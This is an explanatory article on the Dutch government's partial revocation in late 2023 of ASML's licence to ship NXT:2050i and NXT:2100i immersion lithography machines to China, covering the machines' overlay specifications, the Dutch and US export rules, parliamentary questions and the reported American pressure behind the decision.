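# The Dutch revocation of ASML's licence to ship NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines to China, 2023–2024

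## Which machines were these, and why did they need a Dutch export licence?

On 1 January 2024 ASML, the Dutch company that leads the world market for chip-printing machines, disclosed that its government had recently withdrawn part of a licence for 2023 shipments to China of two models, the NXT:2050i and the NXT:2100i. The revocation affected "a small number of customers in China", according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), and the company expected no material effect on its results for the year.

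Both models are lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers with light. They use ASML's second most advanced technology, and until September 2023 the company could export them without a Dutch licence. The new rule required a licence for some machines but not for others whose specifications look almost identical, because of how the machines work.

### How light prints a chip

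A chip has perhaps sixty layers, and a lithography machine prints the pattern for each one. It sends light through a mask that carries the pattern. A lens shrinks the image to a quarter of its size and projects it onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Other equipment then etches the wafer or deposits material on it, and the wafer returns to the lithography machine for the next pattern.

Three quantities decide how fine the pattern can be, as ASML (2023) explains in its annual report. The Rayleigh criterion, a standard formula in optics, ties them together:

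smallest feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

A shorter wavelength prints smaller features, and so does a larger numerical aperture. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus to a point. The factor k1 covers everything else engineers can tune in the optics and the process, and it cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure.

The NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). The numerical aperture cannot exceed 1 in air, so ASML keeps a thin film of water between the last lens and the wafer, which gives immersion DUV its name. Water bends light more than air does, and this raises the aperture to 1.35. ASML's most advanced technology, extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), instead uses a shorter wavelength of 13.5 nm. A tin plasma emits this light, and mirrors focus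 it, at an aperture of 0.33 in the standard machines. With k1 at 0.25, the formula gives about 36 nm for immersion DUV and about 10 nm for EUV.

Immersion DUV can still be used to make advanced chips, because a chipmaker can split a dense pattern over two or more masks and print them in turn, with each exposure filling gaps left by the last. This is called multiple patterning. In an idealised example, a machine that resolves 38 nm can print parallel lines that repeat every 76 nm. If the chipmaker narrows those lines to 19 nm and prints a second set halfway between them, the lines repeat every 38 nm, with gaps of 19 nm, which is too dense for that machine to print in a single exposure.

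The second set of lines must be placed accurately. If it lands 1.5 nm too far to one side, each line has a gap of 20.5 nm on its left and 17.5 nm on its right, an error of about 8 per cent. Overlay is the measure of how closely a machine aligns a new pattern with the one already there. It is given in nanometres, and lower is better. In Raaijmakers (2021), ASML's Bart Paarhuis explains that when overlay is poor, features in neighbouring layers touch over a smaller area, which raises electrical resistance, so the chip runs slower and uses more energy. Every extra exposure adds another chance of misalignment, so overlay matters more to a chipmaker that relies on multiple patterning.

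That is how immersion DUV can make "7 nm" chips (the figure names a manufacturing generation, and no part of the chip has to be that size). The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries designed its first 7 nm process for DUV alone, according to AnandTech's *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV*. Bloomberg's *US Pressured Netherlands to Block China-Bound Chip Machinery* (2024) states that China's SMIC used ASML's immersion machines to make the 7 nm processors for a 2023 Huawei smartphone. Factories with EUV machines still need immersion DUV. They print the first and finest layers with EUV, the following ones with immersion DUV, and the least critical with older equipment.

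### Five machines with much the same lens

The relevant models, from oldest to newest, are the NXT:1970i, NXT:1980i, NXT:2000i, NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. Resolution alone does little to distinguish them. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* (a version of the 1980i), *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* and *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* all list 193 nm light, a numerical aperture of 1.35 and a best resolution of 38 nm.

Each new generation improves overlay and, to a lesser extent, speed. By Raaijmakers' account, the overlay error fell from 3 nm on the NXT:1950i of 2010 to 1.4 nm on the NXT:2000i and 1.0 nm on the NXT:2050i. Throughput rose over the same three models from 175 wafers an hour to 275 and then 295. Paarhuis remarked that it is quite easy to speed up a machine by cutting the time it spends on measurement, but overlay then gets worse, and customers do not want that trade-off.

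ASML responded by measuring faster. Before exposing a wafer, the machine locates alignment marks on it to learn its exact position and how earlier processing has warped it. The NXT:2000i could read 28 marks per wafer at full speed, while the NXT:2050i reads 55 at a higher speed. ASML also stiffened the stage that carries the wafer and wrote a model to correct for bending in the thin foil that keeps dust off the mask, because the bending shifted the image by half a nanometre or more. The NXT:2100i improved further, to 0.9 nm, with a new device for correcting lens distortion and an alignment sensor that uses twelve colours instead of four, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i*.

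The NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i cost €80 million to €90 million each, according to DutchNews.nl's *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence*.

The older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i are closely related. EEJournal reported that when ASML launched the NXT:1980Di in 2015, it offered to upgrade every NXT:1970Ci already in use to the same performance. A later variant, the NXT:1980Fi, handles 330 wafers an hour, more than the NXT:2050i. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* recommends it for "mid-critical" layers, those just above the most sensitive ones.

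ASML publishes several kinds of overlay figures. Dedicated chuck overlay measures how closely two patterns printed by the same machine line up. The machine prints a grid of 49 marks in each exposure field, prints the grid again as a second layer, and measures the offset between each pair of marks. Matched-machine overlay compares two different machines, and cross-matching overlay compares a DUV machine with an EUV one. These last two figures are always higher. ASML's page for the NXT:2000i, for example, gives 2.5 nm for cross-matching. A reader who compared that figure with the Dutch limit, which applies to dedicated chuck overlay, would wrongly conclude that the rules don't cover the machine.

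### The test in the 2023 Dutch order

The EU normally controls exports of sensitive civilian technology through a common list, which did not include immersion DUV machines of this kind. EU law lets a member state add its own licence requirements on grounds of public security, and the Netherlands did so in a ministerial order, Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), published in the government gazette on 30 June 2023. According to the explanatory note, chips made with such equipment can contribute to advanced weapons, so the government needs to check the end user and end use before a machine leaves. The order also covers several kinds of deposition equipment and the protective foils for EUV masks.

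For lithography machines the annex sets a technical test. Any machine with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm needs a licence. A machine at 193 nm or longer needs one only if it meets two conditions together:

- it can produce a smallest feature of 45 nm or less, and
- its dedicated chuck overlay is 1.50 nm or less.

The order sets the k1 factor at 0.25 for the first condition, which gives about 36 nm for all of ASML's immersion machines (0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35), well below the 45 nm limit. A "dry" machine, with air under the lens, has an aperture below 1, so its result stays above about 48 nm (0.25 × 193 ÷ 1) and it does not meet the condition. In practice, then, a 193 nm machine meets the first condition only if it uses immersion, and the second condition determines which immersion machines need a licence.

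| Machine | Dedicated chuck overlay | Distance from the 1.50 nm limit | Licence needed under the 2023 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1980Di | 1.6 nm | 0.1 nm above | No |
| NXT:2000i | 1.4 nm | 0.1 nm below | Yes |
| NXT:2050i | 1.0 nm | 0.5 nm below | Yes |
| NXT:2100i | 0.9 nm | 0.6 nm below | Yes |

The limit is exactly halfway between the values for two neighbouring ASML products. The explanatory note gives no reason for the figure, but whoever chose it very likely had ASML's catalogue in mind. The minister responsible, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that the government had drafted the order "as precisely as possible" (Government of the Netherlands, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023).

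It is much less clear that 1.50 nm marks a boundary between chip generations. AnandTech reports that 7 nm production required a machine overlay budget of 2.5 nm, which the NXT:1980D could already meet. The order mentions no chip generation, although *Chinese chip makers can import critical ASML tools until 2024* (Che, 2023) describes it as covering machines capable of 5 nm chips or better. The rule separates ASML's more precise immersion machines from its less precise ones, but a determined chipmaker can use either to make 7 nm chips, with differences in yield and cost.

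One published number sits badly with the table. A product notice from the NXT:1980Di's launch, *EUV Lithography System* (2015), credits the machine with a dedicated chuck overlay of 1.2 nm, which would put it inside the order. ASML's current page gives 1.6 nm or less and specifies that this holds across the full wafer, so the two figures may rest on different measurements, though neither source settles the point. The way the company and the government have behaved does settle the legal position. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) confines the new requirement to the NXT:2000i and its successors. And the government extended Dutch licensing to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i only in September 2024, a step it would not have needed if the 2023 order had already reached them. (US rules of October 2023 did restrict both for a limited number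 of Chinese plants in the meantime.)

### A licence requirement that the press turned into a ban

Dutch restrictions on ASML's sales to China began with EUV. The government granted a licence to export one EUV machine to China in 2018, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, so the common claim that it never licensed one is slightly wrong. The United States then lobbied hard against the sale. The licence expired unused on 30 June 2019 and the government did not renew it, as Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* established in part from a public Dutch database. The machine stayed in the Netherlands. ASML dates the restriction of EUV to 2019.

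Dutch export controls were extended to immersion DUV machines four years later. The government announced its plan on 8 March 2023 without defining which machines counted as "most advanced", and ASML's *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) gave the company's guess that this meant the NXT:2000i and later models. The text of 30 June matched that guess, and the order took effect on 1 September.

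By that day, the Dutch authorities had already issued the licences ASML needed to keep shipping the NXT:2000i and later models for the rest of the year, according to a company statement quoted in *ASML to ship advanced chip tools to China till year-end* (Ma, 2023). ASML added that its Chinese customers knew it was "unlikely" to receive licences for shipments to "domestic Chinese customers" from 1 January 2024, four months later.

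Many reports treated that forecast as law. Che wrote that ASML would no longer be able to ship the machines from 1 January. DutchNews.nl repeated a statement by the Dutch broadcaster NOS that a formal ban had come into effect on that date, and Bloomberg wrote of "export bans". The order contains no such ban, and its only commencement date is 1 September 2023. Article 2 forbids export outside the EU without a licence from the minister, and names no country. The explanatory note estimates 24 licence applications at first and about 20 a year after that, which would make little sense under a ban. In June ASML had told investors that the government would decide applications "on a case-by-case basis". Sterling (2024) reported in *ASML shares dip after Netherlands revokes licence for some China exports* that a foreign ministry spokesperson gave the same description in January 2024.

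ASML's own wording probably added to the confusion. The licences set the year-end deadline, but in the September statement that Ma quotes, the company said it could keep shipping the machines until then "under the new export control rules", as though the rules had set it.

For a Chinese chipmaker, the licence requirement differed little in practice from a ban. When the order came out, Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* called it "no secret" that applications for Chinese customers would probably fail. According to Export Compliance Daily's *ASML Not Expecting Licenses for Several Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2024), ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors in January 2024 that the company would not get licences to ship the NXT:2000i and later models to China. He said the Dutch and US governments had told ASML in 2023 to expect refusals and had since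 confirmed this. "Ban" is passable shorthand for that policy, but it misdescribes the legal position in the last weeks of 2023. ASML could lawfully ship an NXT:2050i to China then only because it had a licence, which the order allowed the minister to revoke.

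## What exactly did the Dutch government revoke, and under what power?

The Dutch government does not comment on individual export licences, so nearly everything on record about the revocation comes from two sentences that ASML published on 1 January 2024. ASML worded them carefully, and much of the press read too much into them.

### What ASML disclosed

In its January 2024 statement, ASML referred to "a license" for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, and then to "our export license". Bloomberg reported this in the plural, as licences. The difference matters because cutting back one licence is a smaller act than cancelling several. ASML probably held more than one, since in September 2023 it had used the plural for the permits covering the NXT:2000i and later models. The January statement does not mention the NXT:2000i, which also needed a licence. The most likely explanation is that a separate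 licence covered that model and the government left it in place.

The licence covered shipments in 2023, so it had already expired when ASML disclosed the revocation. EU law normally lets an export licence run for up to two years, according to the text of the dual-use regulation in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616*, so the year-end limit was a choice. The government revoked permission to ship certain machines during the rest of 2023.

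ASML said only that the revocation happened "recently", so it is unclear how much of the year remained. The company had its licences by 1 September, which leaves a four-month window for the revocation.

The licence was "partially" revoked, so some of the permission survived. ASML said the revocation affected "a small number of customers in China", which probably means that the government removed certain buyers from the licence while others could still take delivery. But a cut in the number of machines, or an earlier closing date, could also have affected only a few customers.

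ASML expected no material impact on its outlook for 2023 from the Dutch revocation and the October 2023 US rules together, but it gave no figure for either. It also did not name the customers, say how many machines were involved or give the government's reason.

### From application to licence

Under the 2023 Dutch order, an exporter applies to the head of Dutch Customs through the Centrale Dienst voor In- en Uitvoer (CDIU), the customs office that handles import and export licences. The application must give the final destination and the names and addresses of the recipient and the end user. Customs can also ask for the sales contract and a statement of what the buyer will do with the equipment. The CDIU's general form, Belastingdienst's *Aanvraag vergunning uit doorvoer strategische goederen*, already asks for a copy of the signed contract or order.

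So when the ministry granted the licence, it should have known which Chinese companies would receive the machines. It had very likely already examined and accepted the customers that lost their deliveries.

The CDIU issues licences in the name of the minister for foreign trade, but politically sensitive applications always go to the foreign ministry for a decision, according to the Dutch government's annual report on export controls, *Het Nederlandse exportcontrolebeleid in 2023* (2024). The government's guidance page, *How can I obtain an export licence for strategic goods*, adds that the ministry can consult the intelligence services and that applications take up to eight weeks. The order took effect nine weeks after it was published, so ASML had just enough time to get its licences if it applied at once.

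The order relies on the EU regulation for its types of licence. An individual licence covers one end user or consignee, while a global licence can cover several named end users. ASML spoke of one licence and more than one customer, which suggests a global licence, though neither the company nor the government has confirmed that.

Geoffrey van Leeuwen, by then the trade minister, told parliament in written answers that an exporter can make several shipments under one licence while it is valid (*Vragen van het lid Zeedijk*, Tweede Kamer, the lower house, 2024). This explains how a licence could be revoked in part. Suppose a licence names five Chinese chipmakers, each waiting for one or two machines. The minister can delete two of the names, and the other three can still take delivery until 31 December.

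### The power to take a licence back

Article 5 of the order, in its 2023 wording, lets the minister withdraw a licence if:

- the exporter obtained it with incorrect or incomplete information,
- the exporter has not respected its conditions or restrictions, or
- considerations of national foreign and security policy give reason to do so.

The list is not closed. The Dutch text introduces it with "in ieder geval" ("in any event"), which leaves room for other grounds. (The government amended the order in November 2025, as Staatscourant (2026) records.)

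Bad information and broken conditions are standard grounds for revoking a licence in Dutch export law. The parent decree, which the Dutch government's *Besluit strategische goederen* (2024) reproduces in the version that applied until September 2021, lists both grounds for dual-use goods and for arms. A separate article adds cases covered by a Dutch law on integrity screening. The chip order adds foreign and security policy, which is not among the decree's listed grounds. The phrase closely follows one of the EU regulation's criteria for deciding whether to grant a licence. The minister can therefore withdraw a licence for a reason that would have justified refusing it, even if the exporter has done nothing wrong.

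The government probably used that ground here, but this is an inference, because no public document names the ground. The other two, giving false information and breaking the licence's conditions, would each imply a failing by ASML, and neither the company nor the government has hinted at one. Either failing would also have given the government an obvious reason to withdraw the whole licence rather than part of it. Bloomberg's sources also describe a request from Washington, which is clearly a foreign-policy matter.

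The inference could be wrong if the ministry had learned that a buyer was not what the application claimed, or that a machine was going to a different plant. It could then have revoked the licence on the ground of incomplete information without accusing ASML of bad faith. A revocation aimed at a few customers would also fit this explanation, but it is less likely, mainly because nobody involved has suggested it.

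Other European governments may know more, because the EU regulation requires a member state that revokes or "substantially limits" a licence to notify the European Commission and the other member states through a secure channel. The regulation expressly extends this duty to some goods outside the common EU list, but not to goods that a country has put on its own national list, as the Netherlands had done with these machines. It is therefore debatable whether the Dutch government had to send a notice.

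### Could ASML have fought it?

Dutch law offered a way to challenge the revocation. The government's guidance page mentions a right to object when the authorities refuse a licence, except in cases involving arms embargoes. It does not mention revocations, but under the General Administrative Law Act they are the same kind of decision. A company normally has six weeks to file an objection with the authority that made the decision, and can then go to court.

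Exporters have used this route to challenge "catch-all" decisions, in which the government requires a licence for an unlisted product because of where it may end up. A government paper to the Tweede Kamer describes several such cases. In 2003 the country's highest court for trade and industry disputes ruled that a catch-all decision needs less evidence than formally refusing a licence. A court in Haarlem decided another case in 2009.

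Neither ASML's statement nor the minister's answers mention an objection or appeal. This is only weak evidence that ASML did not object, since it could have done so without announcing it. But an objection would probably have gained it little. Objections do not normally suspend a decision, and the licence was due to expire on 31 December anyway, so a successful objection the following spring would have come too late. Only an emergency court ruling could have allowed the deliveries to go ahead, and seeking one would have meant a public dispute with the ministry that decides all of ASML's future applications.

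### What the minister told parliament

On 8 January 2024 Zeedijk, an MP for Nieuw Sociaal Contract, put ten questions to Van Leeuwen about a newspaper report on the revocation. The MP asked, among other things, whether the government had withdrawn several licences, what had changed since it granted them, and whether ASML had already delivered machines of this type to China.

In his reply of 5 February, Van Leeuwen responded to all three by saying that the cabinet does not comment on individual licences. He then explained in general terms that officials weigh the risk of undesirable end use case by case, looking at the product, its possible applications, the end user and the country. Based on that assessment, they may allow an export, refuse it or revise an earlier assessment.

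The last possibility is the closest he came to addressing the matter. It shows that the government considers itself free to change its mind about a licence it has issued, but not that it did so here, or why.

Van Leeuwen wrote that the government had granted "enkele" (a few) licences since September for exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. That count covers everything in the order, including deposition equipment, so the number for lithography machines may be lower. The small number is consistent with ASML's account of a single licence covering several customers, since each licence is valid for several shipments. Asked whether the United States had requested the revocation or promised anything in return, he confirmed only that the Netherlands talks regularly with its partners about these controls.

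Radio Free Asia's *Dutch government withdraws permits for ASML to export to China* treated the minister's reply as confirmation, reporting that the Netherlands "has decided to withdraw permits" for fear of military use. The minister had neither announced such a decision nor explained one. The military risks he mentioned are the general reason for requiring a licence, and the article itself says, several paragraphs later, that he did not answer the question directly.

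MPs had another chance to raise the revoked licence on 29 February, in a committee debate on arms exports, but none did, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2024). Tuinman, of the farmers' party BBB, asked how the government balances security against commerce when it restricts ASML's sales to China. Van Leeuwen answered that national security comes first, that he could not discuss individual measures, and that officials sometimes weigh a measure for half a year. He promised the committee a confidential technical briefing.

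In the same debate, the foreign minister, Hanke Bruins Slot, was asked whether the government re-examines arms export licences when circumstances change. She said it is not the practice to repeat the assessment while a licence is running. Military goods have their own criteria, but if the ministry handles chip equipment in a similar way, reopening ASML's licence within four months was unusual, and something specific probably prompted it.

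### How many machines?

The only reported number of machines is three, and it is ambiguous. According to Bloomberg, ASML's licences covered "three top-of-the-line" DUV machines for Chinese buyers and were valid until January. Bloomberg Law's *US Pushed Netherlands to Stop ASML China-Bound Chip Machines* (2024), a version published late on 2 January, still included that sentence. Taken literally, it means the Dutch government had licensed three physical machines for all of China, but Bloomberg also wrote that it was unclear how many devices the cancellations involved.

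"Three machines" more likely means three models, since the order covered exactly three of ASML's immersion models. Reporters often use "machine" to mean a model, which causes confusion. Techzine's *ASML scrapped shipments to China under pressure from US* reported that "two machines" would not reach customers, when ASML had named two models, and read Bloomberg's figure of three as three orders.

Sales figures weakly support the same conclusion. Bloomberg noted that ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, had told investors in October that the new curbs would affect up to 15 per cent of the company's sales in China. ASML expected total sales of €6.7 billion to €7.1 billion in the fourth quarter, and Sterling reported that Chinese customers would account for almost half of sales in the second half of the year. Fifteen per cent of half of €6.9 billion is about €520 million, or about six machines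 in one quarter at the €80 million to €90 million per machine that DutchNews.nl gives. Three machines in four months looks low by comparison, though Wennink's percentage was a ceiling and he may not have meant it to describe late 2023.

The sales forecast also allows a rough guess at how many deliveries the government stopped. The forecast range is €400 million wide, so if ASML had been on track for the top of it, the company could have lost four machines at €90 million each, or five at €80 million, and still finished inside the range. If it had been on track for the middle, it could have lost only two.

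This is consistent with a small number of machines but doesn't prove it. ASML could have sold machines intended for China to chipmakers elsewhere and lost little or no revenue, so the number could be higher. The company also said only that the effect on its 2023 outlook would not be "material", and the loss of more than five machines could still be immaterial against a full year's sales. The lower limit is more certain because ASML referred to customers in the plural. Unless two of them were sharing a machine, the government stopped at least two.

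## Why was the licence cut back weeks before the end of 2023?

The licence was most likely cut back because the US government asked. According to Bloomberg's anonymous sources, the Biden administration wanted ASML to stop a few deliveries that its Dutch licences would have allowed until 31 December. Neither the US nor the Dutch government has confirmed this, but much of the public record is consistent with it, and American law helps to explain why the US government made a request instead of giving an order.

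### A phone call and a referral

Bloomberg reported that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called the Dutch government in late 2023 about shipments of immersion DUV machines. Dutch officials told the Americans to contact ASML directly. American officials then asked the company to immediately halt some scheduled shipments to Chinese customers, and ASML cancelled a limited number of them. The US National Security Council and the Dutch foreign ministry declined to comment.

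Two Bloomberg reports narrow the four-month window for the revocation, probably to November or December 2023. Bloomberg's sources said the cancellations came "weeks before" January. A later Bloomberg article, republished by the trade outlet AJOT, places the American request after the October 2023 US rules.

In its January statement, ASML attributed the revocation to the Dutch government and did not mention an American request. It referred to the US government only in a separate paragraph, about "recent discussions" that had clarified the scope of the October rules. ASML issued the statement after Bloomberg's story appeared, and the revocation might never have become public without that story.

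Both accounts can be true because they describe different acts. The US government asked for a halt to the shipments, the Dutch government withdrew permission, and ASML did not ship. Bloomberg reported the request and the revocation in the same article and treated ASML's statement as confirmation. It is unclear from either account whether ASML cancelled the shipments voluntarily, making the later revocation a formality, or waited until the Dutch government revoked the licence.

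The second sequence is more plausible. ASML had contracts with these customers, and a supplier is in a weaker position if it drops a sale because a foreign government objects than if it has lost its licence. China's foreign ministry later urged the Dutch government to "respect the spirit of the contract". Waiting for a formal decision would also match ASML's general position. In a reply to the Dutch current-affairs programme Nieuwsuur, ASML (2025) wrote that it applies for licences, that the Dutch government decides, and that national security is a matter for governments.

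It is harder to explain why Dutch officials referred the Americans to ASML, when only the Dutch government could change the licence. One guess is that they hoped the company would quietly postpone shipping a few machines until the licence expired, so that they wouldn't have to make a formal decision. If so, the plan failed, because the government ended up revoking the licence.

### Why Washington had to ask

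The October 2023 US rules covered some immersion DUV machines, and most of the rules took effect on 17 November, while ASML's Dutch licences were still valid. If the rules had applied to the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, the US government could have blocked the deliveries itself.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rules, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), apply the same wavelength and resolution tests as the 2023 Dutch order. They then use dedicated chuck overlay, the same measure as the Dutch limit, to sort the machines into two bands, one for 1.50 nm or less and one for above 1.50 nm and up to 2.4 nm.

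Machines in both bands need an American licence for export to China only if American law applies to them. ASML is a Dutch manufacturer, and the United States normally claims authority over a foreign-made product only if controlled American content exceeds a minimum share of its value, which is 25 per cent for most goods going to China. The October rules removed this minimum for only the less precise band, so any American content in those machines could bring their sale under US law.

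The removal applied only to machines bound for the development or production of advanced logic chips, and only if the exporting country did not already have the equipment on its own control list. The rules define advanced logic chips as those made at 16/14 nm or below, or with transistors that are not flat. The bureau's introduction refers more broadly to advanced chips, a term that elsewhere includes memory, but the binding text is narrower. A footnote on the country exemption names Japan, which had listed immersion machines in July 2023, but not the Netherlands, because the Dutch order covered machines only up to 1.50 nm.

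| Dedicated chuck overlay | ASML models | Dutch licence needed in late 2023 | US licence needed even with little American content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 nm or less | NXT:2000i, NXT:2050i, NXT:2100i | Yes | No |
| Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.4 nm | NXT:1970i, NXT:1980i | No | Yes, for plants making advanced logic chips |

The American rule therefore covered only machines that the Dutch rule did not. The bureau said it saw no need for further controls where another country maintained equivalent ones. This also let the Dutch government regain control over the older models by listing them itself, as it did in September 2024.

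The NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, in the first band, would have needed an American licence only if more than 25 per cent of their value was American, which is unlikely. The NXT:1980i is a similar machine, and the United States would have had little reason to remove the minimum for it if its American content already exceeded 25 per cent. The calls from American officials are further evidence, because they would have been unnecessary if the newer machines had been over the threshold and officials could have refused a licence from 17 November.

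ASML's own description supports this reading. It wrote that the US rules restricted "certain mid critical" immersion systems for a limited number of advanced plants, and it uses "mid-critical" for the work of the NXT:1980 series. IO+'s *ASML, The Netherlands or the EU* (2023) also reported that the rules affected two more of the company's older models. *ASML. Het mirakel in Veldhoven dat Brabant ontwricht*, in Wynia's Week, described an effective American ban on exporting the older machines to China, which overstates the restriction because a Chinese plant making only older kinds of chip could still buy them.

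Since October 2022 the United States had restricted what American citizens could do to help advanced Chinese chip plants, even when the equipment was outside US law. The October 2023 rules exempted Americans working for companies based in closely allied countries, including the Netherlands, so Washington could not easily have stopped the deliveries through ASML's American staff either.

So the Dutch government had the legal power to stop the newer machines, but an American request still carried weight, and ASML had reason to know it. Baazil and Koc (2025), in *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* ("The most important machine in the world"), describe a White House meeting in July 2019 about the sale of an EUV machine to China's SMIC. Donald Trump's side warned the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, that American components would no longer reach the Netherlands if he made the "wrong choice".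 These included a laser that only Cymer, in San Diego, could make, and EUV production would stop without it. Nobody has reported that the US made a similar threat in 2023.

### A Huawei phone and a rush of orders

No official has said publicly why Washington objected to these particular shipments. Bloomberg's articles offer two developments as background.

One possible reason is the Huawei phone with a 7 nm processor that SMIC had made on ASML's immersion machines. A 7 nm chip was well beyond the 16/14 nm threshold at which the American controls were supposed to apply. The phone went on sale at the end of August 2023, only days before ASML's Dutch licences came into use, and Bloomberg reported the link to ASML's machines in October. Dutch officials can hardly have taken the phone into account when they approved the deliveries, so it could be the new information that led them to reopen a licence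 after a few months.

The phone only partly explains the decision to stop shipments of the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. SMIC made the phone's processor with machines it already had, and a chipmaker can reach 7 nm with the older models. Washington learned that immersion DUV in general was more useful to China than it had hoped, and responded by restricting the older machines in the October rules. Stopping the newer ones would make it harder for Chinese plants to improve their yields or go beyond 7 nm, where better overlay matters most.

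According to IEP@BU's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*, US officials had told the Dutch that Chinese companies could make advanced chips on older lithography machines with the help of "booster technologies", meaning mostly American etching equipment.

The other development was the rush to buy before the licences expired, with Chinese imports of lithography machines rising more than fivefold between July and November. This explains the timing better than the phone does. A machine that reached China in December would print chips there for years, whatever the Dutch government decided in January, so the last scheduled shipments could only be stopped before they left. The Dutch trade magazine Computable reported that ASML had already delivered the machines for large manufacturers in the autumn. It gave no source, but such early deliveries would help to explain why the revocation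 affected only a small number of customers.

### The understanding that did not hold back sales

Bloomberg's second article, from late January 2024, gives a third reason, probably the most important. According to its sources, the United States and the Netherlands secretly agreed in 2023 to limit ASML's deliveries to China until the new Dutch restrictions took effect. Sales to China surged anyway, and Bloomberg presents both the October rules and the request to halt shipments as steps Washington took after the agreement failed.

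In January 2023, news organisations reported that the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to join American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Investors were relieved. An analyst at Citi, quoted by Fortune (2023), wrote that the deal made the worst case, a broad ban on DUV sales, less of a concern. ASML said it would keep talking to the authorities while they worked out the rules.

That left the months before any rules applied. In AJOT's version, the secret agreement was a stopgap under which ASML would give customers outside China priority for its immersion DUV machines. Such a promise limits sales to China only while other customers want the machines. If ASML can build ten and buyers elsewhere want eight, two are left for China. If a slump cuts those buyers' orders to four, ASML can sell China six and still serve everyone else first.

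It seems that demand fell elsewhere, ASML lobbied the Dutch government for licences to sell to China, and the government granted them. Sources told Bloomberg that American officials had expected the deal to limit deliveries, but that ASML had not violated the letter of the deal. If so, Washington was really objecting to terms it had accepted, and to Dutch licensing decisions as much as to ASML's conduct.

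Baazil and Koc give a harsher version in their book, published in November 2025. One chapter is about a quarrel in the prime minister's office, and its subtitle refers to a broken gentlemen's agreement and anger in the White House. 3DTested's *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*, a copy of a Tom's Hardware article that draws on the Dutch site NL Times, gives more detail. By this account, the two governments had agreed that ASML would ship only a limited number of DUV machines it was contractually bound to deliver, and would stop further sales. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, allegedly sold more. Rutte told Wennink that the company was entering "dangerous territory" and that the Dutch government felt misled and humiliated.

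These details have been retold at least twice, and some were distorted in the process. For example, the article's opening includes EUV in the agreement, although EUV exports to China had stopped years earlier.

The two versions differ on whether the governments promised priority for other customers or an end to all sales to China beyond existing orders. Nobody has published the terms, so it is quite possible that American and Dutch officials, or the company, understood the agreement differently.

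The harsher version, that the government felt misled about ASML's sales, is harder to square with Dutch licensing. From September the government had to approve each Chinese buyer of the newer machines, so it would be odd for it to feel misled about sales it had licensed itself. The charge makes more sense for the first eight months of 2023, when ASML needed no Dutch licence for any immersion machine and the government had less information about its deliveries.

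The book and the Bloomberg articles are not independent of each other either. Baazil and Koc covered ASML for Bloomberg News, and they write that they returned to their most senior sources for the book. They spoke to more than a hundred people on condition of anonymity. They say they based no important revelation on a single source or on one side of the negotiations.

ASML rejected the accusation in its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025), calling claims in the book "highly inaccurate" and denying that it "would or did consciously and willingly break any agreement" with any government. The statement does not deny that an agreement existed or that ASML sold more than Washington had expected, so both it and the version Bloomberg published in January 2024 could be true.

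The most pointed criticism of the reporting comes from Sanne van der Lugt, a China expert at the Leiden Asia Center. In *ASML deserved better* (2025), an opinion column mainly about a Nieuwsuur report on spare parts, she dismissed the broken agreement as "a thinly sourced scoop". She also alleged that Koc had told her, in a private conversation in The Hague with another China expert present, that the US government had deliberately leaked him the information behind some of his ASML stories. She identified neither the stories nor the other expert, and the column includes no response from Koc.

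Even if the allegation is correct, the leaked information could be accurate. But American officials would have chosen what to reveal, and a story about ASML breaking its word would have suited them. The allegation would cast less doubt on the January 2024 reports. The first led ASML to confirm the revocation. According to the second, ASML had not violated the letter of the agreement, which a hostile leaker would be unlikely to want published.

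According to the book, Washington then wanted ASML to stop servicing machines already in China, and Wennink offered instead to have the company's engineers report on what they saw in Chinese plants. ASML denies making this offer. Fortune (2024) separately reported in April 2024 that the Biden administration was pressing the Dutch government to order a halt to servicing, which supports the book's account of the American demand.

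### Bullying, or a response that came too late

Dutch opinion was divided over the American pressure. Wennink opposed the restrictions publicly, arguing that they would only make China "double up their efforts" to build its own equipment. In January 2024 he told Bloomberg that 90 per cent of ASML's business in China involved mature technology. He had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, and the American objection was about the other 10 per cent. AJOT's article reports that some officials accused the United States of bullying the country's largest company.

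Part of the resentment was about fairness. According to the IEP@BU article, American companies could still sell their most advanced etching equipment to China after Washington stopped ASML's EUV sale in 2019, and the first US chip rules of October 2022 left etching out until Dutch companies complained. The October 2023 rules add new controls on etching equipment, which is consistent with that account.

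Dilan Yesilgöz, the justice minister, took the opposite view, saying in November 2023 that the government should have moved faster to limit the exports. The revocation was not yet public, so she was criticising the policy as a whole, but her remark shows that at least one senior minister did not think Washington had forced the restrictions on an unwilling country. A few months later the opinion weekly Wynia's Week attacked the government for the opposite reason. Wynia (2024), in *Het vestigingsklimaat is bijzaak. Het politieke klimaat zit ASML dwars*, complained that Rutte had done nothing when America banned exports to China.

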